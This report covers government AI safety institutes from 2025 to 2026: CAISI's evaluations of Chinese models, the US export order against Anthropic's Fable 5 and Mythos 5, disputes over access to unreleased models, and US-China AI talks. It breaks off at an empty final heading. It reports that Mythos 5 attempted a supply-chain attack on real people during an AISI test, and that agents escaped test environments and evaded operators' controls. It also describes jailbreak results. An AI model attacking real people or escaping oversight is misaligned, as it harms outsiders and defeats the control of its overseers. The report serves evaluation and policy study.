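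In May 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium to the NIST AI Consortium and added innovation and adoption to its aims, including the promotion of American AI. The consortium's more than 280 member organisations advise NIST on measuring AI. Its six task groups cover testing, the labelling of risks, evaluation methods, the limitations of generative AI, documentation, and chemical and biological security. The old consortium also had a group on chemical and biological security, which NIST restarted. One group still covers bias, but it works with IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and aims to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysis.

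NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* says much of the earlier work will continue. Outsiders cannot easily check this. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* notes that NIST had published no records of the old consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. Outsiders may not learn much more about the new consortium, because its members must sign an agreement that limits their public statements about it to a fixed text.

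### CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has published a series of reports under its duty to assess adversary systems. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told CAISI to study Chinese frontier models and publish evaluations of them, including checks for censorship and Communist Party talking points. For the first report, published that September, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

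NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, with a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Lutnick said the report showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted", but an evaluation of one company's models cannot support a conclusion about foreign AI in general.

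CAISI explained its calculations more fully when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It used nine benchmarks in five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI, 2026). It committed to the set in advance. Two of the benchmarks were not public, so their questions were less likely to have been in a model's training data. Because DeepSeek V4 is an open-weight model, CAISI could run it on cloud computers without the company's help. It then reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check its setup.

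CAISI combined the scores with a method from educational testing, item response theory, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's capability and δ is the task's difficulty. The fitting procedure finds the values that best match all the results, with equal weight for each subject. CAISI then put capability on a scale where every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times DeepSeek V4's. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, while DeepSeek reported results that matched American models about two months old.

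The eight-month lag depends heavily on which tests are chosen and how the subjects are weighted. DeepSeek V4 scored 90% on graduate-level science questions and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, and they were almost level in mathematics. The gap was wider on CAISI's private programming benchmark, where DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%, and in hacking, where they scored 32% and 71%, although CAISI had to estimate DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of tasks. Outsiders can't repeat the private programming test, but publishing it would let developers train on the questions.

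Another weakness affects comparisons of safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers another Chinese model, tested American models with the filters their developers add for the public. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai may use, and acknowledged that results from Z.ai's service might differ. The comparison fairly measures what someone who downloads the model can do, but it is much weaker evidence of how carefully Z.ai runs its own service.

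A mandate to examine adversaries could also lead an institute to seek out unfavorable findings. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is some evidence against this. CAISI judged that the model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and found that no publicly available attack could hijack an agent built on it.

### Changes of work without a change of tasks

In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* explains that the order changes the government's terminology but not which technologies existing law covers. A partnership with Scale AI, announced in February 2025, has continued through every renaming. It produced its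 first benchmark in autumn 2026, a set of 600 chemistry questions described in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

A more consequential change came without any new task list. The Action Plan told CAISI to check Chinese models for censorship, but its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 contain no results on censorship. In a letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked him to justify both this omission and reports that CAISI could no longer publish its model assessments. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the center had stopped publishing its research by November, and two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

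The halt does not cover loss of control, a central concern of AI safety research. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in autumn 2026 CAISSI and two federal security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for developers whose AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or testing. The word "safety" had been removed from CAISSI's name more than a year earlier.

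### Whether "safety" ever meant the same thing

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, argue that governments had never agreed on what safety meant. If so, the renamings matter less. They analysed official policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China dated 2023 to 2025, including the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

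Their method looks at which words occur near each other. A window of 15 words slides along the text, and a program records which terms share a window. For each pair, it calculates normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

NPMI = log[p(x, y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −log p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 1 if the words only appear together, and 0 if they appear together as often as chance would predict. The table gives the word with the strongest link to "safety" in each set of texts. The Chinese term, *anquan*, means both safety and security.

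| Texts | Word closest to "safety" | NPMI | Windows with that word | Of these, windows with "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | health | 0.517 | 975 | 715 |
| United States | robustness | 0.383 | 15 | 14 |
| China | stability | 0.242 | 135 | 128 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU, the United States and China mean different things by "AI". The EU treats it as a product that needs a certificate, the United States as a technical system whose failures need managing, and China as a service that must not disturb social order. Guo and Zhang call this difference structural incommensurability and argue that technical adjustment alone cannot align the three, however willing the governments are.

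The evidence for the American part is thin. If the window moves one word at a time, a single mention of a word falls into 15 windows, so the link between safety and robustness probably rests on one mention. The European result is based on far more text. The American texts also include Biden's executive order, which Trump revoked in January 2025, so they partly describe a policy that no longer exists. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts may differ from what officials do.

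Joint testing is possible even if the three definitions differ. The EU and the United States regulate AI very differently, yet as members of the Network they agreed on some points of evaluation method. Differing definitions matter more when governments decide how to respond to a result, so a measurement mandate protects the exchange of information better than it protects governments' use of it.

### What the narrower mandates cost and protect

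Critics of the British change feared that subjects outside security would be neglected. In UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said that the government appeared to be pivoting from safety to national security. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute*, the AI Now Institute objects to the closer ties with defence, arguing that weaknesses in frontier models could themselves endanger national security.

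Kyle answered that his department already dealt with bias elsewhere. He named both a scheme that supports remedies for discrimination and the department's work on the responsible adoption of AI, but neither obviously involves testing frontier models. Universities and charities can test a model for bias or misinformation once it is public. They are much less likely to see it before release, when a developer can most easily change it. The claim that nobody else studies the dropped risks is therefore too strong for released models, but plausible for unreleased ones.

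The argument for the narrower mandates is that they help institutes survive. The American institute survived after a president revoked the order behind its original task. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw its core mission continuing under a new name with bipartisan support. A year later a House committee advanced a bill to put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Nobody can know whether the institute would have closed under its old name. Its security mandate has not given it stable leadership. The administration removed one director after four days in April 2026, and his successor resigned in July.

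A security mandate has also made some cooperation easier. The British and American governments disagree about much else in AI policy, but both wanted to know how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could hack. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model and published results a week after its release. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

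However, two old allies studying a third country's model is an easy case, and it doesn't show that a measurement mandate lets rivals work together. CAISI also has to look for malign influence in Chinese models, which gives Chinese developers and officials a reason not to share anything with it.

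## Access to unreleased models

An institute can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and most frontier developers are American. Britain has no major developer, so AISI relies on voluntary agreements with companies to test models before deployment, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* explains. The American government is not a party to those agreements, but it can order or persuade the companies to stop sharing, and it intervened twice in 2026. AISI can therefore lose access even when it has no dispute with the company, an example of what Farrell and Newman call a chokepoint.

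### What testing before release makes possible

AISI's first published test results, in May 2024, covered five models that were already public. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reports that all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Testing a model before release gives the developer a chance to fix such flaws before anyone can exploit them, and governments time to prepare for what the model can do.

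Some models never reach the public, so private access is the only way to test them. In April 2026 AISI evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had shared only with selected partners. AISI found that the model could exploit security weaknesses, and ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that other countries then wanted to learn from AISI's work. An institute without private access would have had to wait two months for a public model of the same class.

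That public model was Claude Fable 5, and AISI's test of it shows what testers can find in a few days of early access. Xander Davies, who leads the AISI team that tests models' safeguards by attacking them, described the results on 9 June, the day of the launch. According to The Stack, he and a colleague developed a jailbreak in a few hours that drew harmful answers to single questions. After two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several harmful steps as an agent. Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to comply with a wide range of forbidden requests.

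Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours across earlier generations of models. AISI worked on Fable 5 for more than two days and found only part of one. Anthropic still released the model, although AISI's findings may have led to smaller changes.

A few days of early testing can reveal flaws in a model but cannot show that none remain. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that developers acknowledge many of their evaluations use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and that the results depend heavily on the tools a model has. The developer of a closed model can also strengthen its filters after release. Early access mainly gives an institute time, which matters most when a model can do serious damage in its first weeks.

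### The directive of 12 June

On 2 June 2026 the White House published an executive order that set up a voluntary system for companies to show their most capable models to the government before releasing them or giving them to other trusted partners. A classified threshold would determine which models the system covered. A week later Anthropic released two versions of one model: Fable 5 for the public, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards removed, for a limited group of partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

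At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement applied both in the United States and abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, called the requirement the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

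Although the restriction applied to foreigners, Anthropic switched both models off worldwide, including for Americans. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that sorting customers by nationality was impractical because they share one cloud service. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

The government and the company disagreed about the danger. The letter said that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, but it gave no details. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick acted after Amazon raised concerns about a jailbreak, and officials thought Anthropic had not taken them seriously. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that the jailbreak amounted to asking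 the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

The letter cited two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the department tell a particular company that it needs a licence because a product might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found some factual basis for that worry in the models' reported hacking abilities, but no precedent for using such grounds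 to restrict every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose.

The order also depended on the assumption that letting someone use a model is an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, but not the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export. A bill in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked it.

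Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best argument that access to a model is an export. A rival can ask the model a huge number of questions and train another model on the answers. Through this process, called distillation, the rival can copy some of the model's abilities without obtaining its weights. On that view, access gives away part of the technology. But the export rules already exempt a similar case. Showing a foreigner in the United States the finished program that a computer runs does not count as an export, even though a programmer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

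On 23 June an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew it a week later, leaving the legal question open. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

The order's legal weakness gave foreign institutes little protection. The letter took effect the same evening, and a court could not have ruled in time to help anyone who wanted to test the models that month.

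### The return of access

Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for organisations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained unavailable. At about the same time, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners, also at the government's request.

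On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. According to the Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on standards for releasing these and future models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the whole approach as volatile and damaging to global safety. Even a short interruption is a problem for an institute that plans tests months ahead, because it can't predict when access will change.

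It is less clear what happened to foreign institutes during the 18 days. The order exempted no country, and its definition of a foreign person was broad enough to cover AISI's British staff. The British government asked for an exemption, but The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Washington saw "zero chance" of one. On 16 June, in answer to a question about national security, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been among a handful of organisations with access to both models before their release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). His remark does not settle whether AISI could still use the models that day.

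AISI was probably not on the approved list of 26 June, because Anthropic described the organisations on it as American operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. In July, AISI was testing Mythos 5, though it may have either resumed or never stopped. The order therefore most likely interrupted AISI's work for up to 18 days, but did not affect its pre-release tests, which it had already done.

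### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

In the second episode, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only, and AISI did not get to test it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

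AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, gave a calmer account in a letter to a parliamentary committee, writing that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that no organisation outside the United States had the model. AISI had meanwhile tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so American companies were still giving it some access to unreleased models.

Later in September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, a senior official said the administration wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. The official called this "our policy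 with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said in a speech that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the other models, so the speech does not show whether AISI received Mythos 5.1.

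Narayan credited several weeks of talks with the American government and the companies, some of them at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted in Scotland. NDTV Profit reports that when a journalist asked how long the arrangement would last, he replied that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". But he was very confident that AISI would be able to test the latest models.

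### A ban or a review

News reports differ on whether the American measure was a ban on British access. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* calls it a ban and says it led Anthropic to stop British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1. The senior official told Politico that AISI could have the models once the Americans had finished with them, and Bloomberg similarly described a policy that required White House approval first. Reuters called the measure a "request" in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, published by The Business Times.

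British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access beyond the one model. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* records that Narayan spoke of working to "retain" access. The newspapers described a reversal. A minister who had just negotiated with Washington had good reason to avoid calling the outcome an American retreat.

The test of GPT-6 Astra supports the review account. If the policy applied to every new frontier model, AISI received Astra despite it, presumably after the Americans had reviewed it. Mythos 5.1 fits the ban account better, although Anthropic may have had its own reasons for keeping the model in the United States. Reports of the White House request appeared about three weeks after the launch, and neither Anthropic nor the White House has been quoted as saying that the request caused the decision.

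The longer the American review takes, the less time AISI has to test a model before release. If a company plans to release a model in four weeks and the review takes one, AISI still has three weeks to test it. If the review takes all four, AISI can test the model only after release, just as if pre-release access were banned. None of the published accounts gives a deadline for the review.

The September measure was only a request, but an American developer that received it still had good reason to comply, even if it doubted that the government could enforce the request. Three months earlier, the government had shown that it could shut down a company's best models in one evening. RUSI writes that governments can also require companies to provide what they offer voluntarily.

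### The case for an American review first

The American position has a reasonable basis. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, and whoever has it first can exploit those flaws before anyone repairs them. The American government wanted to repair its own systems before more people had the model. Each new organisation with access also gives hostile intelligence services more staff and computers to target. Testers may be particularly attractive targets because they sometimes use versions with weaker safeguards than the public gets.

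Testing can also go wrong without an attacker. In July 2026, during an AISI hacking evaluation, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they trust, on real people unconnected to the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations to find out why. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

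That incident is evidence that tests of such models need tighter controls, but not that foreign testers are especially dangerous. Anthropic has admitted that its own agents escaped from test environments and breached other organisations. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models. Their investigation gave developers and other evaluators a warning they might not have had if AISI had not been testing Mythos 5.

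The argument about leaks is strongest when almost nobody has the model. Suppose that each organisation with access has the same independent probability *p* of leaking something important. With *n* organisations, the probability of at least one leak is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 2%, the risk of a leak is 2% with one organisation and about 18.3% with ten. Adding AISI as an eleventh raises it to 19.9%, an increase of 1.6 percentage points. The 2% figure is invented, and a secure government laboratory may be safer than the average company, or a more tempting target. But the calculation shows why the leak argument is weaker for Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already given to a set of American organisations, than for a model that only its developer has.

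Delay also harms security. Britain's government has used frontier AI in two pilot projects to find more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities in its systems, so keeping a better model from allies may leave their systems exposed for longer. Axios reported that the June shutdown had weakened allies' cyber capabilities. A short review with a fixed deadline would give the United States most of the protection it wants while doing much less harm to its allies. The review would need to end early enough for AISI to give the developer its findings before release.

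### What other countries could reach

Anthropic's models allow a rough comparison between countries, because the company or officials have said something about who had access at each stage.

| Government testers | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch | The same models, 12–30 June | Mythos 5.1 at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Had access | Both models off at first; some American organisations regained Mythos 5 from 26 June | Some American organisations had access |
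| United Kingdom | Had access | The order barred foreign users, and Britain failed to get an exemption | No access |
| European Union | No access mentioned by Anthropic | The order barred foreign users | No access |
| Japan, Singapore and other Network members | No access mentioned by Anthropic | The order barred foreign users | No access |

The first column is the least certain for countries other than the United States and Britain. Anthropic said it had worked with the American government, AISI and several private organisations before launching Fable 5, and named no other government. The British minister's "handful of organisations" could have included an institute in Japan or Singapore, but neither statement indicates that it did. Access to Mythos 5.1 is much clearer, since de Zoete's letter rules it out for every organisation outside the United States.

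In June, Britain had better access than the rest of the Network because of AISI's relationship with one company. It had lost that advantage by September, after the company restricted a model to American organisations. The institutes in Japan, Singapore and elsewhere had less access to lose, but for information about the strongest models they depended on what the American and British institutes chose to tell them.

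The EU's AI Act gives the AI Office legal powers to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, and appoint independent experts to do so. Unlike the American threshold for early review, these powers have a published legal basis. They may also make companies more cautious. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator and could use what it finds against them. Developers are probably more willing to give access to a voluntary tester such as AISI, which has no such power.

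European law would have helped little in June or September. The AI Office could demand access to a model, but an American company under an export order would then have to break either European or American law. The company could also avoid the conflict by not offering the model in Europe. Anthropic's worldwide shutdown in June had that effect, although that was not the company's reason for it.

Countries outside the Network had even less access. By June, Anthropic had discussed sharing the early version of Mythos with a few organisations in India but had not yet done so, according to The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable*. RUSI expects such restrictions to push some countries towards open-weight models, many of which are Chinese.

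There is no comparable evidence that the Network's institutes can test Chinese models before release, so they appear to get access only when the public does. CAISI could test DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 because their weights were public. The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 was fast, but that does not imply that Moonshot AI had agreed to provide early access.

That timing is a serious weakness for open-weight models. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours, and could have changed its filters just as quickly. A company that has published a model's weights can correct the next version, but it cannot take back copies people have already downloaded. Testing before release is therefore most valuable for open-weight models, which China's leading companies often publish, and the Network has no known way to do it.

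## What rival states can share about AI risk

An AI safety institute without access to a model can still learn about it from an institute that has access. But rival states have good reason to share little with each other, because test results that show a model is dangerous also show what it can do.

### Why a warning can help a rival

Suppose a government tester finds that an unreleased model can break into a power company's control network. Another institute can check this only if the tester reports which version of the model it used, what tools and instructions it gave the model, and how many attempts succeeded. The Network's members want evaluators to describe their methods in this much detail. But a rival's intelligence service could learn from the same report that the attack is feasible, roughly how much effort it takes, and how to get a model to carry it out.

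*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives an example of a testing method that also improves performance. Telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks. Evaluators use the instruction to elicit a model's capabilities, and some developers have since built it into their reasoning models. Even a test that doesn't improve performance can help a rival, because anyone trying to build a dangerous capability needs a way to measure progress.

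The table sorts five kinds of safety information by what a rival could gain from each.

| Information | What a rival could gain | What is easier to share |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Ways to draw out a model's best performance, and a measure of progress towards a dangerous capability | Reporting formats, statistical methods, tests for bias or false content |
| Test results | An estimate of how far ahead or behind it is, and of which attacks work | Results for public models, or whether a model crossed an agreed threshold |
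| Vulnerabilities | A way into a computer system or past a model's safeguards | Flaws that the owner has already repaired |
| Incident reports | Evidence of what an agent can do and how quickly the victim noticed | The time, the systems affected, and whether the agent has stopped |
| Safety techniques | A more reliable model, which is also a more useful one | Ways to prevent accidents that do not improve performance |

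Unrepaired vulnerabilities are especially hard to share, because a government that keeps a flaw secret may be able to exploit it. Evaluation results become less sensitive once a model is public. When AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3, they probably told Chinese readers little that the model's developer couldn't have measured itself.

Building some tests also requires secret information. A realistic test of whether a model could disable a country's power grid may need detailed knowledge of that grid. Bucknall and colleagues mention early work on secure test environments that keep the test data private. These might allow one country to run another's test without seeing the questions, although the score would still reveal some information.

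### Where rivals could cooperate

Bucknall and colleagues assess each area of safety research for four risks. The work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than it helps the state sharing it (the relative-gains problem), expose secrets about other strategic technology, or let a hostile partner do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in jointly written software.

They apply these criteria to verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluation. They do not fully rank the four, but they consider verification and protocols less challenging for rivals than infrastructure and evaluation.

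Verification means checking a claim somebody has already made, such as that a model was trained on a particular dataset. It only confirms or refutes that claim, whereas an evaluator who asks what data the model was trained on may discover something new. Checking how much computing power a company used for training is therefore unlikely to improve anyone's models. The checking process still carries risks, because inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security systems, and a state that helped design the checks could build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools openly and paying people who find flaws in them.

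Protocols are agreed procedures, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a standard for protecting model weights. Writing them carries little technical risk because they mostly record what all sides already know. The greater risk is political, because states and companies often try to shape international standards to their own advantage.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because it has many uses. For example, computers bought for safety experiments can also train dangerous models. Software frameworks for running evaluations, such as AISI's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot, are much safer to share. Joint evaluation could reveal elicitation methods, and a full joint test may also require giving the partner access to the model and the systems around it.

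The division into easier and harder areas is useful but crude. Bucknall and colleagues put infrastructure in the harder group and verification in the easier one, yet sharing a framework like Inspect may well be safer than letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. They acknowledge that their lists of risks and areas are incomplete, and they did not study the benefits of cooperation in each area. This matters most for protocols, which are easy to share largely because they contain little that the other side doesn't know. Sharing them can still make two countries' test results comparable, but neither country will learn from them that a particular model is dangerous.

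The paper also shows that safety knowledge can pass between countries through academic researchers as well as governments. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and it remained first through 2022, when the data end. Most American papers on the subject had no foreign co-author. Such university research can spread general techniques, but governments are unlikely to learn from it what an unreleased model can do.

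### The Singapore Consensus

More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for AI safety research that followed a conference in Singapore on 18 and 19 May. The Chinese contributors came from universities and companies including Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. Two worked for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also took part, as did officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office and India's electronics and IT ministry.

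Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) use the term "areas of mutual interest" for research and information that competitors can share at little risk to themselves. They compare this to aviation, where Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but work together on safety information and standards. Their three broad candidates in AI are certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards and risk evaluations.

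Rival states can share risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer must act. Two governments could agree, for instance, that a model must not give substantial help to people carrying out cyberattacks, without revealing anything about either country's models. But to apply the threshold, each government needs a test for whether a model has crossed it. A government that wants to check the other's result may have to ask for the methods that are hardest to share.

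The contributors also say that countries share an interest in managing the misuse of open-weight models. They recommend research on shared incident reporting, secure facilities for outside evaluators, and hardware that would let a company or state prove it is keeping a promise without exposing confidential information. Some of these tools do not yet work well enough for governments to rely on.

The Consensus is more optimistic about joint evaluation than Bucknall and colleagues, although it cites their paper in support. The word "certain" may explain some of the difference, since both groups think cooperation is safer on some evaluations than on others. Their agreement on verification and standards is weaker evidence than it looks, because at least four people, including Yoshua Bengio, Sören Mindermann and Ben Bucknall, worked on both documents.

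Chinese and American companies agreed on a research agenda in 2026, which fits Haas's theory that experts keep a common language when relations between governments are poor. But the organisers revised the text of the Consensus until it reflected broad agreement, and this process favours points that nobody strongly opposes. The Consensus also does not oblige any participant to share test results.

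### The official talks

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 for talks on AI, which Presidents Biden and Xi had authorised at a summit in California the year before. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, says in the newspaper's *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

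Six months later, in Peru, the two presidents agreed to keep human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. This was easier than sharing safety information because neither side had to disclose anything about its models. According to Sullivan, the incoming Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks. The administration changed its mind in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed officials in both capitals. Before Trump visited Beijing that May, the two governments quietly discussed an emergency channel for AI.

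They returned to the idea on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the two sides. According to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026), Bessent said that the United States had proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive, and as part of trade consultations.

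Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week and agreed on an AI incident channel and a regular dialogue (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). But the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The two governments had agreed to talk and to warn each other, but had published no detailed rules for doing either.

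In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Bucknall and colleagues' terms, best practices are protocols, one of the easier areas for cooperation. Exchanging them would not require either government to let the other test a model, or even to reveal a score. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent also described the channel as a direct way for either side to warn the other promptly of serious incidents.

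US-China relations over technology worsened before Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected. At the meeting three days later, Xi told Trump that their countries should work together against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that neither side announced a major breakthrough.

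Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. Without a text, neither government can easily show that the other has broken the agreement, or even that both understood it the same way.

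It is unclear whether the round due by November took place or led to any agreement. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the dialogue should discuss next, still described it as a future event on 24 November. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gives the date as 27 November and says that the two governments were preparing for it within their trade consultations.

The talks survived the new chip restrictions at least until the Shenzhen meeting, whereas in Geneva export controls had taken over the discussion. But placing the dialogue under the officials who handle trade makes it vulnerable to a trade dispute. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. If the truce collapses, Bessent and He may have little time or goodwill left for AI.

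Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows. In his view, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to give much away. Trump has also promised to oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI. An incident channel may still be achievable, because governments can report accidents without slowing their AI development.

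### What an incident channel needs

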